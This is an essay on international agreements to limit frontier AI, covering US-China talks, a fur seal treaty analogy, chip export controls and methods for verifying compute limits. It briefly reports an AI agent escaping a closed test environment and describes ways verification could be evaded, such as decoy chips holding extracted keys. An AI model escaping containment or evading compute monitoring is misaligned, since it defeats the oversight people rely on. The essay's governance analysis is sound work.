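OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November 2026 post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

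Altman and Brockman suggest measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

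In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a "way of saying there are no limits." That is a little harsh, because requiring a company to prove that its safeguards work could hold it back if somebody independent judged the proof. As the proposal stands, though, nobody could tell whether a company had broken the rule.

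*Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) said that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime." The new proposal partly shares this problem, because a company that reaches a limit without adequate safeguards has to stop, at least for a while, and its rivals will want to know that it has stopped.

### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

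Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit how it develops AI. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, gives November as the date of the next exchange.

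CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Both presidents had rejected recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

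The most specific result was on military use, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves companies free to build more capable models.

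The fur seal talks had gone further than this by February 1888, when Britain and the United States had agreed on the dates and area of a closed season. A lasting settlement still took another 23 years.

### Will it take a crisis?

Some experts doubt that governments will agree to serious limits under present conditions. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that binding rules on many aspects of AI are "close to impossible." In their view, the United States has no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that expose its models' confidential weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, to outsiders. Countries such as Britain are relying on AI for economic growth, and many poorer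 countries care more about access to the technology.

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may come only after a disaster makes inaction unacceptable. They point to the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl accident and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They still want governments to draft treaties and set up emergency contacts now, so that governments can act quickly when a crisis comes.

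The paper came out before the September and November summits, but those meetings don't refute it. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited cooperation is possible, and the new incident channel resembles the emergency contacts they recommend.

The argument about American incentives is weaker. A government can regulate its own companies without a treaty, but it needs one to restrain foreign companies, as the United States learned from its sealing ban of 1897. If American officials came to fear Chinese models as much as American ones, they would have a reason to want an agreement.

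The history of the seals partly supports the idea that governments wait for serious damage before acting. Britain resisted a full ban while Canadian sealing was still valuable, and accepted one after most of the business had collapsed. But enough seals were left for the herd to recover. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest safety problems may appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, governments that wait for a crisis could act too late.

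### How many governments have to agree?

On this point an AI agreement looks easier, at least at the start. The fur seal agreement needed four governments to join, while Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition starting with the United States and China could probably bring in or hold back everyone else.

The two governments might not have long to do it. The Paris rules bound only Britain and the United States, and Japanese ships started hunting the American herd eight years later. Scher and colleagues estimate that a third country could catch up with today's leading AI developers in about two years.

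### Is there a gain to share?

Here AI is much harder. Protecting the seals produced more seals, and the governments could count the skins, sell them and divide the money.

The main benefit of restraining AI would be avoiding a disaster. Nobody could measure that benefit or divide it into shares, as the convention did with sealskins when it gave Japan 15%. Every country would also be safer, whether or not it had cooperated. The United States could stop sending skins to a government that cheated, but it could not deny that government protection from a worldwide catastrophe.

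In 1911 the ban itself enlarged the herd that funded the side payments. Limiting AI would not produce money this way, so governments would have to fund any side payments from another source, such as the profits from AI that the agreement still allowed.

### Does the activity visibly ruin itself?

Canadian sealers could see their business failing as the herd shrank, which made it cheaper to persuade Canada to stop.

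AI companies are getting richer as they advance. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 broke records. Wilkinson and colleagues cite $110 billion in private American AI investment and an expected $98 billion in total Chinese investment in 2025. Canadian sealing became cheaper to end with time, but restraining AI companies will probably get more expensive for as long as they keep growing.

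AI development does produce warnings. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a closed test environment. AI is also harder to limit by agreement because an incident like this doesn't automatically make the next model less profitable, whereas killing too many seals reduced later catches.

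### Is it useful in war?

Sealskins had no military value. If Japan had cheated for a year, it would have gained some money, and the other governments could have responded the next year.

Advanced AI could matter far more to national security than fur seals did, which makes it much harder to restrain. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the race between the United States and China as a contest for an advantage that the loser could not match. Whether or not such an advantage is possible, governments that believe in it will worry that a single successful violation could decide the race. The threat of ending the agreement afterward would not deter a government that expected to be too far ahead by then to care.

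### Would the companies resist?

Private owners did the hunting at sea, and they had considerable influence. In 1905 Britain refused a small change to the closed season after the Victoria Sealing Company's directors rejected it.

AI companies are far larger than the sealing businesses were, and they hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail. But only a few are at the frontier, and some of their leaders are asking for limits. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. Sealing owners had offered to quit if someone bought their ships, but they didn't ask for stricter rules.

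It's unclear how much of this support would survive a rule that significantly burdened the companies. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, but the same competition may be why Anthropic chose a wait of 14 days instead of 60. Leaders could sincerely want a binding rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, so their current behavior doesn't settle the question.

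### How fast do things change?

The governments took almost two years after signing the Convention to finish authorizing each other's patrols to arrest sealers, but the delay did little lasting harm because seals breed slowly.

A similar delay could make an AI agreement obsolete before it took effect, because AI changes so quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the largest AI developers. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Scher and colleagues believed their proposal would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warned that new methods could weaken it.

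### Do the governments agree on the facts?

British, Canadian and American experts agreed on many facts about the seals in 1897, and officials could later check the herd's recovery by counting pups. The governments never fully agreed on what had caused the herd's decline, but they didn't need to, because Canada could accept 15% of the skins without admitting that its sealers were to blame.

There is no comparable way to measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while most put it lower. Political leaders also disagree. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said AI must stay under human control.

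A simple example with made-up numbers shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose that building superintelligence first is worth 50 to a government, letting a rival do so costs it 50, and a catastrophe costs it 1,000. If both countries build it, neither gains an advantage. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country builds it or both do. The table gives the average result for one of the two governments:

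| What happens | 1% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 39.5 | −55 |
| Both build | −10 | −100 |
| Only its rival builds | −59.5 | −145 |

At 1%, the government does better by building, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Canada and Japan faced much the same problem with the seals, and solving it required payments and closed markets.

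At 10%, the government prefers to stop if its rival stops, and to build if its rival builds. Nobody has to pay it to stop, but it has to be confident that its rival isn't secretly continuing.

The change comes at about 4.8%. If building first were worth 200, it would come at about 17%, so governments are willing to accept more danger when the military prize is greater.

Disagreement about the facts therefore makes an AI agreement harder than the seal treaty. It could become the easier of the two if both governments became convinced that the danger was high. Canadian sealers would have profited from hunting while others abstained, but no government would want to win a race that it expected to kill its own people.

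### Is arms control a better comparison?

The military value of AI, the rivalry between two powers and the fear of secret violations suggest that arms control is a more useful precedent than a treaty about seals. Scher and colleagues draw on restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

Arms control has rarely involved paying states to limit their weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their shorter- and intermediate-range land-based missiles, each gave up the same kind of weapon and neither paid the other. One exception was a 1994 deal in which the United States promised to arrange fuel oil and two reactors for North Korea if it froze its nuclear program. That deal broke down in 2002. The Convention gives a longer and more detailed record of how payments can sustain an agreement.

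Payments matter most when restraint requires some countries to give up more than others. A freeze on AI might look unfair to China if it preserved an American lead, or to the United States if it took away the chance to extend that lead. A third country with a promising AI industry might resemble Canada in 1911, since it would lose a business while the larger powers gained most of the security.

Arms control is therefore probably the better guide to the central bargain between the United States and China, because each would mainly fear that the other was cheating. The fur seal treaty is more useful for bringing in other countries. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes elements of both. It lets the United States and China each check compliance independently, and suggests offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they join.

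## Could payments and trade restrictions bring states into an AI agreement?

### Who would pay, and who would be paid?

In 1911 the United States and Russia made most of the payments, because they owned the two large herds and gained the most from the ban.

The United States comes closest to that position in AI. Its companies are among the leaders, and its government has unusual influence over who can buy advanced AI chips. But it can't control the supply alone. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), American chip restrictions have needed help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

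The comparison fails because the United States had already banned its own people from sealing at sea by 1911, so it gave up some skins under the Convention but no ships. An AI agreement would restrict American companies heavily, and American officials might ask why they should pay other countries as well.

China could ask for compensation too, because a freeze might leave it behind. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a very dominant United States might share some benefits with rivals to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect sharing with rivals to be harder than sharing with friendly countries.

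Payments make more sense for countries with smaller AI industries. In early 2025, companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also trying to build frontier models. Like Canada in 1911, these countries would give up a business while larger powers kept most of the advantages.

Deciding which countries qualify for payments would be hard. Countries without sealing ships got nothing under the 1911 convention. If an AI agreement paid only countries with serious AI programs, others would have a reason to start one. Negotiators could base the payments on the AI program each country had before talks began, but a country that expected to catch up later would object.

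Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines would lose some sales under an AI agreement that cut off outsiders, much as London's fur dealers lost business under the Convention and got nothing in return. Ignoring their losses would be riskier than ignoring the fur dealers' losses, because the agreement would depend on these countries' help.

### What could governments offer?

Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefit that countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and money. The choice among them matters because some are hard to take back and some could help the recipient build a rival model.

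| Payment | Can the payer take it back? | Could it help build a rival model? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only by stopping future payments | Yes, if the recipient spends it on AI |
| Online access to a model | Yes, at any time | Somewhat, by helping researchers |
| Chips delivered to the recipient | Not easily | Yes |
| A model the recipient can download | No | Yes |

Online access looks safest for the country offering it, but that safety makes it less attractive to the recipient. A country might reorganize its hospitals and offices around an American model and then lose access in a dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that such a broken promise could leave a country more dependent than before. They also warn that powerful governments could use the benefits to pressure weaker ones on other issues.

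Canada and Japan had a similar worry in 1911, and the advance and the guaranteed minimum number of skins partly addressed it. An AI agreement could copy both. The payer could build a data center in the recipient's country before that country closed its own frontier program, and guarantee a minimum amount of computing each year. The payer would then risk the recipient keeping the data center and restarting its program.

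A joint laboratory is the proposal that most resembles the fur seal bargain. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one, along with a global moratorium on advanced AI development outside it. Every signatory would share the scientific and economic benefits and have some influence over the work. The Convention similarly stopped the hunt at sea, left the killing to the countries that owned the islands, and divided the skins among the signatories.

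The joint laboratory would, however, have to produce something worth sharing, and do it safely. The people killing seals on the Pribilofs already knew how to do it, but Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. If they are right, a joint laboratory would also have to hold off on building it.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) describe a less exclusive version, a Frontier AI Collaborative, that would develop or acquire advanced AI and give countries a legitimate way to use it. They also think a neutral group with its own powerful AI could make it less dangerous for a country to fall behind in a race.

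Some people object to treating these benefits as bargaining chips at all. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. One of its examples is the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Meanwhile, mothers and babies died in births that forceps could have made safer.

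A benefit works as a bargaining tool only if the government offering it is willing to withhold it. Withholding a new medicine punishes patients for a decision their government made. Governments could avoid the worst of this harm by sharing medicine and other essentials with everyone and bargaining only over benefits such as large amounts of computing power. That would weaken the incentive to join, but probably not by much, since a government that wants frontier AI for strategic reasons is unlikely to give it up in exchange for medicine.

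### How much would a 15% share be worth?

Suppose the United States gave two countries each a 15% share of an AI company's revenue, the same share that Canada and Japan each got of the Pribilof skins. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so each country would receive about $7.5 billion a year.

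$7.5 billion a year is a lot for a country with a small AI industry. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion to build, so each country could buy one like it every year. But $7.5 billion is only about 8% of the $98 billion that Chinese AI investment was expected to reach in 2025, which is far too little to replace China's AI industry.

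OpenAI also has no profit to share. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Giving away 30% of that quarter's $10 billion in revenue would have raised the loss to $13.9 billion. The Convention had the same weakness in the 1920s, when the United States gave away skins while losing money on the seals. Those losses, however, were small enough for a government to ignore.

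It's also unclear whether the payments would grow. As the seal herd recovered, it produced more skins for everyone. But if an AI agreement stopped companies from training better models, competition might push down the price of existing ones, and a 15% share of revenue would be worth less. If the agreement only slowed development, revenue could keep rising, but companies would also have more to gain by breaking the rules.

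### Can money outweigh a military advantage?

Payments can't do much to keep two rivals in an agreement when both are equally tempted to cheat. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of catastrophe, each government would gain 39.5 by building superintelligence alone and nothing if both stopped. Each would therefore need a payment of 39.5 to make stopping as attractive as cheating. But if the United States paid China that amount, the United States would be left with −39.5 from stopping and an even stronger reason to cheat.

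The fur seal agreement avoided this problem because the United States had little interest in sealing at sea and profited as the herd recovered. With AI, quick detection would help more than payments, because if the other government noticed the cheating and started building again, both would end up at −10.

A third country with little chance of winning could be satisfied with a much smaller payment, which the United States and China could afford. A 5% chance of getting a prize worth 50 would be worth 2.5 on the same scale, and less after subtracting the danger.

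Some governments would care more about protection than money. A country that gives up frontier AI might fear attack by one that kept it, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues include security among their inducements. Sharing defensive tools could also benefit the giver because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, AI for cyber defense could stop attacks before they spread across borders. They compare this to how the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China, to prevent collisions in space.

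Sharing more powerful technology can backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI races in which sharing narrows the gap between the leader and a country that had fallen behind. That country may then decide it can win and join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

There is also no obvious way to guarantee that payments would continue. If the United States obtained superintelligence and a decisive military advantage, it could stop sharing, and other countries could do little about it. Canada and Japan could at least have sent their ships back to the Bering Sea if their payments had stopped.

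### A country can use its own model at home

A Japanese captain who broke the ban still had to sell his skins, and most of the buyers were in countries that had closed their markets. But a government that trains a forbidden AI model can use it in its own army, laboratories and companies, so it doesn't need foreign customers.

Trade restrictions on finished AI would therefore hurt some countries much more than others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an international organization that would certify countries that met its standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A small country whose companies depended on exports might join to keep its customers. China would have less to lose because its domestic market is huge.

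Blocking what a country needs to build the model would be more effective. For AI, the equivalent of closing ports to the sealing fleet would be cutting off the supply of chips.

Scher and colleagues take this approach in their draft treaty. Only members could own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members.

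### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them from data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to prevent this, which took effect on 19 November.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) summarizes the American rule. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers already providing this much have 90 days to get a license. Citing the risk that chips would be diverted,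 the government also began requiring licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The rule depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't escape it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. This addresses a problem the sealing powers faced for decades, as Americans and Canadians kept hunting on ships registered in Japan.

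The definition of "significant" shows that the rule has a different purpose from a safety agreement. The threshold equals the processing power of about 760 H100s, which would cost roughly $24 million. Running at half speed, these chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, and Scher and colleagues would ban any training above that amount. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to compete at the frontier, but it would not enforce a ban that strict.

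Losing access to foreign data centers may still hurt Chinese AI companies considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

### How long could chips be used as leverage?

China is far behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

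The shortage starts with chip production. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, as its Chinese rival Huawei. That gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. But Nvidia also gets nearly 3 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, and that should grow to 9 times by 2028. Together, these advantages give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei hopes to narrow the gap with a new design that stacks circuits vertically, but the first AI chip to use it isn't due until 2030.

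These figures suggest that access to foreign chips will remain valuable to China for several years, but they don't mean that China could be forced to stop. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable, but will train on Chinese ones at a higher cost when they can't. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

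An AI agreement would need China as a member, because cutting off new chips would not take away the ones China already has. The Inner Mongolia data center has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and, at half speed, could reach the computing threshold for the proposed ban on training in about seven hours. China's lag therefore matters much less under a fixed limit than it would in a race.

If China and the United States both joined, they and their suppliers could cut off almost any other country's supply of AI chips. A country such as Brazil or the United Arab Emirates could not build a frontier model without chips from one side or the other. If China stayed out, it could sell its own chips to countries that refused to join, although it will probably have few to spare for some years.

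This leverage could fade, as London's control of the sealskin trade did when Americans learned to dye skins themselves. Restrictions may speed this up by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips.

### Models that anyone can download

Companies release some models as *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. A government outside the agreement could do so too, and member states could not take the model back.

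Dennis and colleagues count open models as a way to share the benefits of AI. The Indian government, for example, encourages developers to build local applications on them. Users still pay for computing, but they don't need permission from the company that made the model.

Open models reduce the value of access as a payment. A country gains little by joining an agreement to get the best American model if a free one is nearly as good. Open models also cause leakage, as sealers did when they moved to Asia. Because models, unlike sealskins, can be copied without limit, any number of outsiders could take one that cost a member billions of dollars to train and improve it for far less.

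Neither large power seems ready to stop this. The November rule formally removed an American control on model weights from a broader January 2025 rule. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

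Under an agreement to limit training, members would have to stop publishing new models near the limit, because outsiders could start their own training from them. The agreement would not have to recall models already in circulation, which would be impossible.

### Would the restrictions ever lift?

In 1911 a Japanese company could escape the import ban by giving up hunting at sea.

The American chip rule applies to Chinese companies because they are Chinese, and no promise about safety would exempt them. The rule may help the United States stay ahead, but it gives China no reason to accept limits on AI.

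An earlier American rule came closer to rewarding good behavior. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the January 2025 rule was meant to let countries and companies obtain the most advanced models and large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. Even this rule was designed to keep the technology secure, not to get other countries to limit their own AI.

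In January 2026 the United States also became more willing to let China buy some chips, including Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials would consider applications case by case instead of presuming they should refuse them. Sellers had to show that American buyers would have enough chips, have the chips tested in the United States and check who would use them. These conditions applied to each sale, and China's government didn't have to restrain its companies in return.

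The United States could offer China chip sales as a side payment for accepting limits and inspections. The payment could be large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that many would equal roughly 37 of the data centers in Inner Mongolia. American companies would also make money on the sale.

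The Council uses this estimate to argue against selling the chips, because they would help Chinese companies catch up. Unlike the sealskins given to Japan, which didn't make it better at sealing, chips given as a side payment would make China better at AI. Such a payment would be safe only if the United States could check how China used the chips, perhaps with monitoring built into them.

China would also have to believe the offer. The threat to withhold chips is believable because the United States already restricts them for its own reasons. The promise to lift the restrictions is doubtful, especially after American rules changed direction three times in two years. A treaty that scheduled chip deliveries for each step China takes would make the promise somewhat more credible.

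### What the Montreal Protocol adds

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, shows that payments and trade restrictions can work together among far more countries than the four in the fur seal convention. It had 21 members when it took effect in 1989, and every country had joined by September 2009 (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014, *Governing the invisible commons*).

Rich members paid poorer members' compliance costs, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett argues that the payments mainly moved the problem, because the treaty now had to get rich countries to keep paying poor countries to cut their pollution, rather than get rich countries to cut their own.

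The trade restrictions became stronger as more countries joined. Suppose that a country saves 10 units by staying out but loses 1 unit of trade for every member. It would stay out of a treaty with five members and join one with fifteen. The threat of restrictions also helped after countries had joined. When Russia warned that it might not comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked.

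Payments and trade restrictions together are less certain to work for AI. Epstein and colleagues link the Montreal Protocol's success to other advantages as well, including better scientific knowledge, a small number of major producers and the availability of substitutes. They caution against drawing firm conclusions from a single case. AI chips also have few major producers, but governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Chemical companies could sell a different coolant for refrigerators, whereas a company that gives up a more capable AI model has no harmless replacement that does the same job.

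Customs officers would also struggle to recognize goods made with a banned model. The Montreal Protocol included a threat to restrict products made using the banned chemicals, even if they no longer contained any, but its members never carried it out. Barrett thinks such a rule would be impractical for climate change, because making almost anything causes some emissions. AI use could become just as widespread. A drug or software designed by a banned model might look like any other, so restricting chips would be easier than restricting what people make with them.

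Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest when countries have the most to gain from it, because they need harsh penalties to prevent free riding and are reluctant to impose them. The United States has less reason to be reluctant about cutting off chips, since it loses some sales but also protects its lead in AI. Taiwan and the Netherlands would lose sales too, but they have no such lead to protect.

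These countries would have to take part before the threat could work, so negotiators might copy the 1911 condition that nothing took effect until every essential government had ratified. Taiwan would make that difficult. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China claims it as its territory and would not accept it as an equal member of a treaty. Even with less at stake, the United States refused to attend a fur seal conference in 1926 because it did not recognize the Soviet government. An AI agreement would probably have to cover Taiwan's factories through a separate arrangement with the United States.

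## Could an AI agreement be checked, and kept up to date?

An officer on patrol in 1914 could recognize a sealing schooner by sight, and a customs inspector could see that a skin had no official mark. An AI training run is much harder to recognize because it takes place inside a data center, where the same chips could lawfully be used to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' job into checking that a country's statements about its large-scale computing are true and checking that it has no undeclared large-scale computing.

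Enforcing the ban on hunting at sea required looking only for hidden sealing, because all commercial sealing there was illegal. Governments declared the killing on land, but each counted its own seals and certified its own skins without outside checks. An AI agreement that let companies run existing models and train small ones would involve a lot of declared activity, so it would depend heavily on the outside checks that the Convention left out.

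The draft by Scher and colleagues makes hidden activity easier to find by banning anyone from keeping more than a few AI chips outside monitored sites. A secret data center would then break the rules whatever its chips were doing, much as American courts presumed illegal sealing when officers found sealing gear on a ship. But inspectors would still have to work out what the chips in monitored sites were doing.

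### What could inspectors use?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how close they are to being usable. The table gives the ratings for the main ones and adds two methods from Baker and colleagues, whistleblowers and interviews.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Who owns each chip | Needs engineering | Chips sold before it began |
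| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering | Theft of a chip's secret key |
| Inspection of data centers | How many chips are there | Usable now | Inspectors can't watch everything |
| Power monitoring | Large computing sites | Usable now, roughly | Other computing looks similar |
| Classifying work from power and network data | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Little testing against disguise |
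| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether a declared run was genuine | Needs research | Both sides must trust the computers that replay it |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip performs | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Nearly ready | Staff may be loyal or afraid |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that most methods need years of work, but argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if inspectors can enter a data center and count the chips, the chips don't need to transmit their location.

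If they are right, the first inspections depend more on what governments will allow than on engineering. China would also find chip counts easier to accept than the inspections Wilkinson and colleagues think it would refuse, because inspectors can count chips without seeing a model's weights.

### Finding the chips

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record every owner until the chip was destroyed. This is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen in 2023, using a fairly broad definition of "advanced."

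The millions of chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for them using sales records, power data and tips from employees. They reject relying on voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

After finding a chip, inspectors could check remotely that it stayed in place. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. According to research that Ansari cites, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, anyone who extracted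 the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity could put the key in a decoy near the server and move the real chip elsewhere.

Power use could help reveal large sites, but smaller ones would be easy to miss. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes, yet it took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, 58 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

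Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) over ordinary internet connections between continents. It isn't clear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones, but inspectors still can't safely ignore small sites.

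### Finding out what the chips are doing

One way to check an agreement resembles a financial audit. The data center records everything its chips do, inspectors check samples of the record, and the operator shows that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run.

The record would have to be nearly complete. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year. A run of 10^24 operations, the level at which the proposed ban starts, would take up about 0.6% of that. An operator who accounted for 99% of the chips' work could still break the ban with the remaining 1%.

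Inspectors could check the record by repeating parts of the training. While training a model, the developer would regularly save copies of the weights and note which data it used. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them and see whether they got the same result. To keep the weights secret, they would have to do this on computers that both countries trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

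Software can also estimate what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it recognized AI training 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody was trying to fool it. Even without cheating, if the software wrongly flagged 5% of lawful jobs, a data center that ran 1,000 of them would have 50 false alarms.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the world. The chips could still run models, but training a large model across many groups would be inefficient. Training methods that need less communication could also undermine this approach. Ansari cites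 research in which developers trained large models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

Baker and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence, including devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, and interviews with staff. A government that evaded one of these checks might be caught by another. The researchers suggest a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet.

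Employees may be the best source of information in the early years. The United States learned who was working on Japanese sealing ships partly from its consul in Victoria, who needed no special equipment. A secret AI project would also require many skilled people, some of whom might talk. But if a country punishes leaks harshly, the absence of leaks would be very weak evidence that it has no such project.

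### Checks built into the hardware

The H100 already has counters that track its operations. Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably tamper with them.

A stronger design would add a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. Building meters into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

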